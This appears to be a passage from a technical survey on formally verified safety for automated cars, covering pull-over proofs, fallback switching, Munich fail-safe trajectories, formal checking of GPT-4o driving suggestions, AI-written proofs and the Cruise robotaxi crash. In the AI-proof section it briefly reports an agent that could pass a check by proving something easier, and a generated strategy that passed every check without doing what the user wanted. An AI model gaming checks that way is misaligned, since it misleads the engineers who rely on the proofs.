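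A : [P] α [Q] : G.

They introduce it with a car that follows another in a single lane and has to stop at or beyond a marked point:

- P, the precondition: the car is moving, and the gap to the car ahead is larger than the RSS distance.
- α, the program: brake to a set minimum speed, continue at that speed to the marked point, then brake to a standstill.
- Q, the postcondition: the car is standing still at or beyond the point.
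- G, the guarantee: the car never touches the one ahead.
- A, the assumption: the car ahead stays above the minimum speed, and its acceleration and braking stay within known limits.

Proving the quintuple means showing that if P is true at the start and A stays true, then the program ends with Q true, and G is true throughout. If A fails partway through, G is guaranteed only up to that moment. The car then needs another program, with its own quintuple and a weaker assumption.

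### Working backwards from the shoulder

Proving the whole pull-over at once would be very complicated, so the group splits the manoeuvre into parts. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) sets out the four parts for a car that merges between the two neighbours.

| Part | What the car does | What must be true at the end |
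|---|---|---|
| Get ready | Accelerates, cruises or brakes in lane 1 | It matches the front neighbour's speed and has a safe gap to both neighbours |
| Enter lane 2 | Cruises, then brakes | It is entirely in lane 2 |
| Enter the shoulder | Cruises, then brakes | It is entirely on the shoulder |
| Stop | Cruises, then brakes | It is standing at the stopping point |

The derivation starts with the bottom row. Suppose the car is on the shoulder at speed v, d metres before the stopping point, and brakes at a comfortable rate b. It can stop in time if v² ≤ 2·b·d. This is the same inequality as for the braking car in the first section, with the stopping point in place of the obstacle. At 10 m/s with b = 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop. If it has 50 m, it continues at constant speed for 3.75 s and then brakes for 2.5 s.

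In the row above, the car is still in lane 2. It has to reach the shoulder with enough room to stop, so the lane change must end with v² ≤ 2·b·d. The lane change also has a safety condition that the car keep the RSS distance from the front neighbour. If the car starts with at least that distance and is no faster than the neighbour, the gap cannot shrink, because the car does not accelerate during the lane change and the neighbour's speed is constant. The precondition for entering the shoulder is therefore that the car is in lane 2, no faster than the front neighbour, at least the RSS distance behind it, and far enough from the stopping point to brake.

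The same reasoning gives a precondition for entering lane 2, which must also account for the car ahead in lane 1, and then one for getting ready. This works because statements in the logic can be chained. If one program leads safely from P to Q and another from Q to R, running them in sequence leads safely from P to R.

Merging behind both neighbours needs a separate chain, and a car can get ready in several ways, so the complete derivation is a tree. Each path through the tree has its own precondition. The safety condition for the whole pull-over is that at least one precondition is true, and the proper response is to carry out a path whose precondition is true. The switch must hand over command while at least one precondition is still true.

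### Two fallbacks and two guarantees

The derivation assumes that all the other cars keep a constant speed. If the front neighbour brakes while the automated car is accelerating towards the gap, the calculated path may no longer be safe.

Eberhart and colleagues therefore use two fallback controllers. The *pull-over fallback* takes command from the main controller when the car is about to lose its last way of reaching the stopping point. The *braking fallback*, which only applies the car-following rule from the previous section, takes command from the pull-over fallback when another car changes speed or a gap becomes too small. They call this graceful degradation because a weaker guarantee remains when the assumption behind the stronger one fails.

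While the pull-over fallback is driving, the switch monitors whether the gap ahead is larger than the RSS distance, whether the same is true in the next lane if the car is about to move there, and whether every other car's acceleration is zero. The logic has a new construct for this, which runs a program while a condition is true and interrupts it as soon as the condition fails. An ordinary loop would check the condition only after each complete pass, which might be after the lane change.

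Eberhart and colleagues proved two theorems about this pair of fallbacks:

- **If the other cars never change speed,** the automated car stops at the chosen point on the shoulder. On the way it always keeps more than the RSS distance from any car ahead in its lane.
- **If the other cars may change speed,** but those behind keep a safe distance, the automated car always keeps at least the RSS distance from any car ahead in its lane.

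The first theorem is easy to prove once the pull-over fallback has its own proof. Nothing interrupts that fallback when the other cars keep their speed, so adding the braking fallback makes no difference. For the second theorem, the group had to show that the braking fallback can keep the car safe from any state in which it might take over. It can, because the pull-over fallback keeps the RSS distance until it is interrupted, and the braking fallback needs only that distance.

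When the braking fallback takes over, the proof no longer guarantees where the car will stop. The second theorem's postcondition is "true", which every state satisfies, so the theorem holds whether the car stops on the shoulder, in lane 2, or halfway across the line between them.

### How to avoid switching for ever

A car that has stopped or slowed in a traffic lane should try again to reach the shoulder, so the layered design lets the pull-over fallback resume once the road allows it. But if the driver of the front neighbour keeps tapping the brakes, each tap switches control to the braking fallback, and each release switches it back. The car never hits anything, but it might alternate between the two fallbacks forever without completing either.

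Safety margins reduce switching slightly. The pull-over fallback regains command only if the gaps exceed the RSS distance by more than the margin at which it lost command. Small fluctuations around a single threshold therefore do not cause a switch, but a driver who brakes repeatedly still can.

Eberhart and colleagues give two ways to rule out endless switching. The first is to limit how many times the braking fallback can hand back control. Once it reaches that limit, it stays in control until it has finished. The second is to require the braking fallback to run for a minimum time before it can hand back control, and to prevent it from doing so after a fixed total time. If the minimum is half a second and the total is 30 s, it can hand back control at most 60 times.

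Both methods guarantee that the manoeuvre ends, but only by abandoning its goal in some cases. The car may stop in a traffic lane because it has used its last return, even if the way to the shoulder has just become clear. The logic cannot determine the right limit on returns, because that depends on how dangerous it is to stop on that particular road.

The group proved only what it calls partial correctness for the complete design, which also includes the main controller. Under the constant-speed assumption, the car will be at the stopping point if the manoeuvre ends, but the theorem does not rule out a manoeuvre that never ends.

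### Runs with Mazda's planner

The group tested the layered design in simulation. The main controller was a research prototype of a planner that Mazda provided and that has no connection with its products. At each step, the planner generates many short candidate paths and picks the best according to a cost function. The researchers varied the stopping point, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when the other cars braked. There were no collisions, and the car reached the stopping point whenever the other cars did not brake.

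The front neighbour braked in two reported runs, so the assumption behind the stronger theorem failed. In both, the automated car started at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s. The rear neighbour was almost level with the automated car, the front neighbour was 30 m ahead, and the car in lane 1 was 90 m ahead.

In one run, the stopping point was 180 m away. The pull-over fallback soon took over from Mazda's planner and accelerated to merge in front of the rear neighbour. The front neighbour then braked at 3 m/s² from 1 s to 1.5 s, which would slow it to 8.5 m/s. The braking fallback took over and slowed the car in lane 1. Once the neighbour had stopped braking, the pull-over fallback took over again, found that merging in front was still possible, and brought the car to the stopping point. The paper's timing is inconsistent, because its account of the run has the braking end at 3.5 s.

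In the other run, the stopping point was only 120 m away and the neighbour braked from 1.5 s to 3.5 s, slowing to 4 m/s. By the time the pull-over fallback regained control, the car could no longer merge in front safely, so it braked, merged behind the rear neighbour and reached the stopping point.

These runs show why the design needs a way back from the braking fallback. In both, the car reached the shoulder although no theorem guaranteed it would. But the researchers selected them as notable examples, so they don't indicate how often the car would succeed in traffic where people brake.

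### What the assumptions leave out

All of these results come from simulation. The switch interrupts the pull-over fallback unless every other car's acceleration is exactly zero, and human drivers do not hold their speed that precisely. In real traffic, the braking fallback would therefore take over almost at once, and the stronger theorem would rarely apply. A real system would need to tolerate small accelerations, and the proof would have to allow for them.

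Both theorems also assume that the other cars stay between the legal minimum and maximum speeds, so neither covers a neighbouring car that brakes to a standstill. This gap looks fixable, because the RSS proof for car-following covers a front car that stops.

The assumption about cars behind is harder to accept. The group justifies it with the usual RSS argument that the automated car is not responsible if it is hit from behind. But the braking fallback may engage in the middle of traffic, just after a lane change, when the driver behind has had little time to adjust.

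Another problem is that the assumption requires a safe gap to any car behind in the same lane, regardless of which car made the gap too small. While the automated car is changing lanes, it counts as in both lanes, and a car beside it can count as a car behind. If the automated car steered into that neighbour, the assumption would be false, so the second theorem would still hold. The pull-over fallback should not do this, because it has to establish a safe gap to both neighbours before merging. But this protection comes from the design of the manoeuvre, and the second theorem would not rule out a fallback that lacked it. Selvaraj and colleagues' faulty braking controllers passed their proofs for a similar reason.

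The National Institute of Informatics describes the result as a theorem that "no accidents will occur" as long as the rule is followed. This is accurate only if other road users follow their rules too. The pull-over model also leaves out pedestrians, and in October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian while pulling over.

### One proof for each situation

The pull-over proof covers one arrangement of lanes and cars. Hasuo estimated in 2023 that each new scenario takes about one person-month, and said that different traffic laws and customs need different rules. He expects the rules to accumulate into a common library, because a correct proof never becomes invalid. The proof does stay valid, but a new traffic law or a car with weaker brakes can make its assumptions false.

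A rule can also be dangerous in a situation it wasn't derived for. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) cites a report that the autopilot in the CARLA driving simulator behaved dangerously at an intersection even with an RSS library as its safeguard. The library was essentially applying the car-following rule there.

Haydon and colleagues extended the method to a car that turns right across the path of an oncoming car in left-hand traffic. Intersections are difficult because each car can be in several phases, such as approaching, waiting or crossing, and the proof has to cover every combination. The researchers model each car separately as a graph of phases, and software combines the graphs. A person has to choose the manoeuvre, and an algorithm then works out the conditions under which it is safe. In experiments, the conditions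 it found were safe and not overly cautious.

This automates the most tedious part of the derivation. The result still depends on everyone following the rules, including pedestrians, who need only follow common-sense ones such as not jumping onto a highway. The researchers consider this assumption realistic because safety architectures can enforce the rules on cars, and law and social norms can do so on people.

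The 2022 proof covered the pull-over manoeuvre but not the switch that decides when to start it. Kobayashi and colleagues modelled both in Event-B, a method in which engineers start with a simple model and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the more detailed model still satisfies the constraints of the simpler one. Their simplest model only limits the car's position and speed after each control cycle. The next adds the two controllers and the switch, and the last adds the exact timing of cruising and braking.

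Trying to complete these proofs led to the correct switching rule. The switch must look two cycles ahead, because its decision takes effect only in the next cycle. With a cycle of 0.1 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the car travelling at 10 m/s on the shoulder would have to hand over command with about 15.6 m left, although it needs only 12.5 m to stop.

Kobayashi and colleagues modelled only the last two parts of the pull-over in detail and described how the other two would follow. They had to complete every proof by hand because the tool's automatic provers handled real numbers poorly. They also left out sensing errors and suggest adding safety margins to account for them.

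### Proofs written by AI

Since then, language models have automated much of this manual work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, the theorem prover Strauss and Mitsch used for the RSS car-following rule. The model analyses the problem and proposes a proof. KeYmaera X checks the proof and reports where it fails, and the model summarizes what it has learned before trying again.

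The researchers tested this on five control problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X's own automation could prove none of them, but with GPT-5 it proved all five, with a limit of $24 in model calls for each. The cooling system proof had once taken a human expert three days, and GPT-5 completed it in about an hour and a half for less than $13. When the researchers replaced the summaries with a full list of earlier attempts, GPT-5 proved only two of the problems.

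At worst, a wrong suggestion from the model wastes time, because KeYmaera X accepts only valid steps. In this respect the model is like the main controller in a Simplex architecture.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to barrier functions and to the related functions used to prove that a system is stable. A language model proposes a function and, where the system needs one, a controller. Then either an automatic solver checks the required inequalities or an AI agent writes proofs of them for the theorem prover Lean. LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 test problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt and no feedback.

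The agent may write only the proof. The definitions and the theorem stay fixed, and a check rejects unfinished proofs and extra axioms. Without these restrictions, an agent could succeed by proving something easier. A shared library of definitions makes it easier for people to check what a theorem means. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) begins to build one, pairing each kind of safety certificate with a theorem that gives the exact conditions under which the certificate is valid.

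In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, people supplied the equations of motion, the limits on the controls, a disc in which the system starts and another it must never enter. The AI then produced a controller and a circle around the starting disc that the system can never cross, and proved the last inequality in Lean on its third attempt.

For the pull-over, this kind of system could do much of the work that takes a person-month per scenario, such as finding invariants, deriving preconditions and writing out the proof. None of the five problems in the GPT-5 study involved road traffic, but the train problem combines control decisions with continuous motion, as the pull-over does. Kabra and colleagues also had the model construct control strategies and the starting conditions under which they work, and it succeeded in four of the five cases.

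People would still have to decide whether the car should stop on the shoulder, how hard it may brake, how many times it may try again, and what it may assume about the driver behind. An AI system given the second pull-over theorem, with its assumption about cars behind, has no reason to reject it, because the theorem is true. Kabra and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem when they removed the planning step from their system. One of the strategies it then produced passed every check but was not what the user had asked for.

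## Fail-safe trajectories: checking every plan against what the law allows others to do

Each pull-over proof in the previous section covers one arrangement of lanes and cars, and somebody has to derive it before the car drives. A group at the Technical University of Munich has the car's computer do the checking during the drive. Several times a second, it checks the current plan against everything the surrounding road users could legally do next, and the car follows the plan only if it passes. The check uses the actual road and traffic, so nobody has to list the situations in advance.

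The specification is *legal safety*, which means the car must never cause a collision as long as all other road users obey traffic law. Like RSS, it leaves out crashes that others cause. But its assumptions about their behaviour come mainly from legislation, such as the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and less from a developer's parameters.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published the full method in a 2020 journal article, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. According to the Technical University of Munich (2020), the software works with all standard motion control programs.

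### One planning cycle

The cycle begins with *set-based prediction*. For each road user, the computer calculates a reachable set for every moment of the next few seconds, which contains all the places that road user could legally be. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, the speed limit is 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), and the car can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². After one second it will be between 7.5 and 12.4 m further on. After three seconds it will be between 10 m further on, if it braked to a stop, and 40 m, so the set is 30 m long plus the length of the car.

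The main controller then supplies an *intended trajectory*, the car's planned path and speeds. This plan is based on what other road users will most likely do, so it often runs into one of the growing sets a few seconds ahead. The car would hardly move if the computer rejected every such plan, so the computer keeps the first part, up to the last moment from which the car could still get out safely whatever the others legally do.

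At that point the computer attaches a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency path that avoids every reachable set and ends in a state where the car can remain safe. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) describes how to compute one within milliseconds. The computer first checks whether braking in the lane is enough. If not, it plans a swerve into the next lane. It plans speed and steering separately, using simplified equations that standard solvers can handle quickly.

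The car may follow the combined path only if the computer has found both parts. Otherwise, the car continues on the path from the previous cycle, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end. The check acts as the switch in a Simplex architecture and the fail-safe trajectory acts as the fallback, except that here the computer builds a new fallback for every plan.

### Why a way out always remains

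The safety argument is the same induction as for the Simplex architecture, applied to planning cycles. The car starts parked, which is safe. In every later cycle, it either switches to a new verified path or, if the check fails, keeps the old one, which already ends safely.

In the experiments, a fail-safe trajectory lasted five seconds. If it ended half a metre behind a braking lorry, the car could still crash afterwards, so each trajectory must end in an *invariably safe* state. This is defined recursively as a state from which the car can always reach another invariably safe state without a collision. Standing still in a suitable place qualifies, as does following another car at a safe distance, because the rear car can brake whenever the front one does.

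Computing all invariably safe states would take too long, so Pek and Althoff use two tests that each identify some of them. The first checks whether the car can brake in time. The distance it needs is the RSS following distance without the allowance for accelerating during the response time. The second checks whether the car can swerve in time. The distance needed for this is the car's speed multiplied by the time it takes to move one lane sideways, minus the distance the front car covers while braking.

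Under the limits used in the test drives, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 13.9 m/s needs about 28 m to brake but only 17 m to swerve. At 5 m/s it needs 4.6 m to brake and 6.2 m to swerve. A state has to pass only the braking test or the swerving test, so at city speeds a free neighbouring lane lets the main controller stay in control for longer.

The proof also depends on which stopping places count as safe. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, the British academic Harold Thimbleby objected that the 2020 article treats stationary cars as safe, when on British motorways they often are not. The Munich group does, however, keep fail-safe trajectories from ending inside an intersection.

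### On the test track and in Munich traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 tests with a BMW 7-series on a test track. Some used a deliberately bad main controller that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one test, this controller accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it. The fail-safe trajectory began after 7 s, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the foam car. In other tests, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a car that had cut in and braked hard, and into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian. In the three tests they describe in detail, the check took 13 to 26 milliseconds. The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 tests, but the moving road users were simulated for safety.

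In his doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) tested fail-safe trajectories on recordings of real traffic in and around Munich. In one scene, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds, the computer could not rule out that an oncoming car would arrive before a cyclist had cleared the way, so the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car at the edge of the intersection. Once the cyclist had passed, the plan passed the safety check and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic. In another scene, the car changed lanes. The first fail-safe trajectory led back into the old lane because a car behind in the new lane might legally have sped up, but the car completed the change without needing the fallback.

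Pek repeated the left turn with a main controller that ignored all other traffic. The car still turned safely, but it braked at up to 6 m/s². The safety guarantee does not depend on the quality of the main controller, though a poor one makes the ride less comfortable.

To find out how often the fallback would intervene in ordinary driving, the researchers recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17 km commuter route in March 2019. They treated the driver's steering and acceleration as the intended plan and ran the checks afterwards. On the trip with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed, or 98.36%. Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand.

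| Reason the check failed | Number | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian stepped into the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The solver failed to find an existing solution | 14 | No |
| A vehicle left the mapped road for a car park | 7 | No |

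More than half of the interventions were unnecessary. The longest of these would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 s. Pek and Althoff thought passengers would not immediately notice it, but that seems optimistic for braking at an average of 2.7 m/s². Still, most of the causes look fixable, and a failure rate below 2% in dense traffic is low for a method that considers every legal movement.

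### From a paragraph of law to a formula

Like other road users, the automated car must obey traffic law, and a computer can check this only if somebody first translates the text into logic. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) shows how this works for the German rule on following distance, which says that drivers must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely if it suddenly brakes.

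The first step is to replace ordinary words with measurable conditions. "Far enough" becomes a gap larger than the distance d from the braking test above. The second step is to write the rule in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "at some moment". The rule becomes

G( precedes(other, car) → keeps_safe_distance(car, other) ).

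In words, whenever another vehicle is ahead of the car in its lane, the gap between them is larger than d. A program can test this formula on any planned path. The full version also deals with a vehicle that has just cut in and made the gap too small.

The formula for d is exact, but the law does not specify the reaction time or braking limits to use in it. Lin and colleagues chose a reaction time of 0.4 s and a braking limit of 6 m/s² for the automated car. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and the front one can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is about 31 m. With a reaction time of 1 s, it would be 49 m. In a simulator study, Pek took the German legal minimum to be a time gap of roughly two seconds, which is 60 m at this speed. All three gaps are defensible readings of the same law, though the longest is almost twice the shortest.

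Another German rule forbids braking abruptly without reason. In its formula, abrupt braking requires a justification, which Lin and colleagues define as the car carrying out a fail-safe action. This keeps the rule from blocking the fallback, but it also makes every emergency stop by the fallback legal under the rule, even one that was caused by a solver error like those in the Munich recordings and led to a rear-end collision.

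Two rules can also conflict. In one of Lin and colleagues' scenes, a car approached a junction too fast to keep the required distance without braking abruptly. No ordinary action satisfied both rules, so the fail-safe trajectory brought the car to a standstill.

### Checking a language model's decisions

The Munich check accepts plans from any source, and Lin and colleagues applied it to a large language model. In their system, SanDRA, software describes the traffic to the model in words. The model then suggests three actions in order of preference, such as "accelerate and change to the right lane". SanDRA translates each one into temporal logic. "Stop", for example, becomes FG(standstill), which means the car eventually stops and stays stopped.

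For each suggested action, the computer calculates every state the automated car could reach by carrying it out while avoiding other road users and, optionally, obeying the traffic rules. If no states are left at some moment, the action is impossible and the computer tries the next one. If all three fail, or the model's output arrives too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

In one scene, the user told the car to "drive faster". OpenAI's GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right lane, then moving there at the same speed. Both would have led to a collision with the vehicle ahead in that lane. Its third suggestion, slowing down in the current lane, passed when the computer checked only for collisions.

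In this check, the computer treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction within limits, so the computed set is slightly too large. An empty set therefore proves that an action is impossible, but a non-empty one does not prove that a real car can carry it out. The guarantee comes instead from the fail-safe trajectory that the computer prepares in parallel.

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, on a simulated motorway, with 30 runs in each of three traffic settings. The table lists the results for the settings in order. Distances include only the runs that finished without a collision.

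| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Share of time in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 117, 95, 102 m | none |
| SanDRA, checking only the others' most likely movements | 83%, 73%, 83% | 114, 94, 99 m | about 7% |
| SanDRA, checking all their possible movements | 100%, 100%, 100% | 114, 89, 86 m | 4–8% |
| The same, with traffic rules for the car | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86, 70, 72 m | about 26% |

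When plans were checked only against the likely movements of other cars, collisions still happened because those cars sometimes did something unlikely. Set-based prediction eliminated the collisions and, in the lightest traffic, only slightly reduced the distance the car travelled. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance much more, partly because many runs started with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake first. Even with the rules added, the car obeyed all three only about two thirds of the time.

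The check took 33 ms on average, while GPT-4o needed 5.6 s to answer, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 167 m. A much smaller model running on a local computer took 0.67 s. Writing the traffic rules into the prompt made the model's first suggestion only slightly more likely to be safe.

### Lawbreakers and timid cars

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. The same objection applies to their assumption that others obey the law. Ron Chrisley, an academic in the Science Media Centre's collection, wrote that it would be "cold comfort" to a victim's family that the car had not strictly caused the crash. A car that expected common offences could avoid some of the collisions they cause.

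The Munich group replies that the prediction can drop a legal assumption for an individual road user. In one recorded scene, a pedestrian walks along the pavement looking at his phone and then crosses in front of the car. Under the group's definition, pedestrians may not cross in front of passing vehicles, so the legal prediction would have excluded this movement. Pek removed the restriction for this pedestrian in advance, and the car slowed in time.

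But a person made that decision, knowing what the recording contained. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could make the decision in a real car. Noel Sharkey doubted that a car's sensors could tell if somebody was looking at a phone, and Chrisley asked how the system would recognise children away from a school. The proof covers what happens after the car drops the assumption, not whether the car will do so in time.

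The opposite complaint is that the car will be too cautious. Benjamin Heydecker expected low speeds and stop-go driving, and John McDermid noted that in one of the article's examples the car would spend more than half its time on a fail-safe path. Althoff said in the Technical University of Munich's announcement that simulations had shown no loss of driving performance. The commuter recordings support his claim for ordinary driving, as do the distances SanDRA's car covered in light traffic. In denser traffic, however, SanDRA's car covered up to 16% less distance than DiLu's, even without the traffic rules. None of these tests shows how real drivers would respond to a car that brakes for reasons they can't see.

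Pek also had 31 people try cruise control with and without the safety layer in a driving simulator. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five scenarios and more comfortable in three. But the version with the safety layer also received information about cars cutting in, which the ordinary version ignored, so that may explain some of the improvement.

The two complaints are hard to satisfy together. A third of the failed checks in the Munich recordings occurred because the prediction lacked right-of-way rules. In one, it allowed for an oncoming car turning left across the BMW's path. Adding the rules would prevent these interventions, but the car would then rely on the oncoming driver to give way. Each law added to the prediction shrinks the reachable sets, but the proof no longer holds if somebody breaks that law.

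McDermid also raised the problem that the planner and the check will probably share sensors, so an object that the sensors miss or misclassify can mislead both. The Munich software enlarges the reachable sets when measurements are uncertain, and it places imaginary road users at the edge of the car's field of view in case somebody is about to appear there. But neither precaution helps if the software fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view, because the method assumes that it detects every obstacle in view.

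### Planning for a hazard before it is certain

A fail-safe trajectory begins at the last possible moment, which keeps interventions rare but can make them harsh. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of dealing with a possible hazard. A *reactive* method follows its normal plan until it has observed or reliably inferred the hazard, then applies a fallback. A *proactive* method adjusts its plan while the hazard is still uncertain.

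Suppose a car travelling at 13.9 m/s is 45 m from a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and it will take two seconds to become clear whether the pedestrian will step out. A reactive car holds its speed for those two seconds. If the pedestrian then steps out, the car has 17.2 m left and must brake at 5.6 m/s². A proactive car might slow gently at 1 m/s² from the start. It would then have 19.2 m left at a lower speed and could stop by braking at 3.7 m/s². If the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the car has lost 2 m/s and can accelerate again.

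Proactive planners usually find such a compromise with a *scenario tree*, which has one branch for each possible outcome, here "steps out" and "stays". The branches share a trunk, during which the car must do the same thing in every scenario because the outcome is not yet known. The planner optimises the trunk and all the branches together, so the first two seconds must leave a workable continuation for both outcomes. Zheng and colleagues stress that the choice between the two methods depends on whether the outcome is settled, not on how likely it is, since a pedestrian who will probably stay put can still step out.

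The Munich method has features of both. The computer prepares the fallback before anything has gone wrong and accounts for every legal movement by other road users, whereas a scenario tree covers only the outcomes its designers included. But the main controller plans as if the most likely future were certain, and the car doesn't change its behaviour until the check fails. Pek acknowledges that the most comfortable manoeuvre would start earlier.

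Zheng and colleagues recommend combining a proactive planner, as the main controller, with a reactive safety layer that can overrule it. Every branch of the plan can also be required to end in one of the safety layer's invariably safe states. They found that researchers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the car, such as a failed sensor, and increasingly use proactive ones for uncertain behaviour by other road users. These methods usually come with formal guarantees for physical hazards, but developers still depend mostly on testing for situations that the car has never met or that it misinterprets.

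## The Cruise robotaxi of October 2023: a fallback manoeuvre that caused harm

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi hit her too, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision, and the taxi began to pull over, a fallback manoeuvre meant to get it out of traffic. It dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries.

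The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents and examined the car's design.

### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars crossed the intersection towards a crosswalk on the far side, which a woman had entered against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table are relative to the moment the robotaxi touched her.

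| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk | 2.5 m/s |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 6.0 m/s |
| −4.7 s | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops | 6.7 m/s |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 9.7 m/s without braking | 7.9 m/s |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 8.2 m/s |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 8.5 m/s |
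| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 8.3 m/s |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops for the first time | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | rises to 3.4 m/s |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by braking 0.78 s before contact, just as she landed 6.6 m ahead. The braking command came half a second later. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people need 2 to 3 s to react to an unexpected hazard at night and then more than a second to brake.

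Exponent also wrote that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to accept given Exponent's own figures. At that moment the robotaxi was about 23 m from the point of contact, and at 7.9 m/s a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 6 m. The software was tracking both the Nissan and the woman, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own path, so it didn't check whether the two might hit each other.

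Koopman adds that the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other steps to protect the pedestrian.

The police found the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. A definition of safety based on blame might therefore excuse the robotaxi's first impact. It is less useful for judging the dragging, which was the robotaxi's own action. RSS and the Munich group's legal safety are both about avoiding collisions, and the dragging happened after the collision.

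### Stay put or pull over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose either an emergency stop, in which the car stayed where it was, or an "outermost lane stop", in which it drove on until it was out of the way of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape with another vehicle, since a car standing in a lane can cause a second crash.

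The software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user. It had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian shortly before impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect its choice of manoeuvre. The choice depended on the location of the impact, which the software worked out from the object's last tracked position. The car's lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, had a poor view of the area close to the bumper and picked up only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected the pull-over.

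The second error was in the map. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have tried to pull over. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. With either a correct impact location or a correct map, the car should have stayed where it was.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then drove on. The woman's body held it back, and one wheel began to spin. Four seconds into the manoeuvre, a monitor for mechanical faults detected that the wheels had turned by different amounts and triggered a stop. Without that, the car might have continued for up to 30 m to find a place to stop. The software never identified a person under the car, although a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

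Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman argues that the software should have needed their permission to move, because its recent data showed that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. This seems right, and waiting would have caused little disruption on a city street at night. Exponent similarly said that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without looking.

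### What the recall changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 on two grounds. According to the suspension order, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, the car's behaviour raised concerns that Cruise's driverless test vehicles also "lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" in incidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise failed to disclose the pull-over when it met the department the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection, but that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

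The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, was also investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. In November, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a car that had collided with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path could pull over when it should have remained stationary. With the updated software, the robotaxi would have stayed in place after the collision on 2 October.

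Cruise estimated that the old software would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over 5 million miles. Even a fault this rare matters, because the Mobileye team's figure for human driving is equivalent to about one death per 30 million miles.

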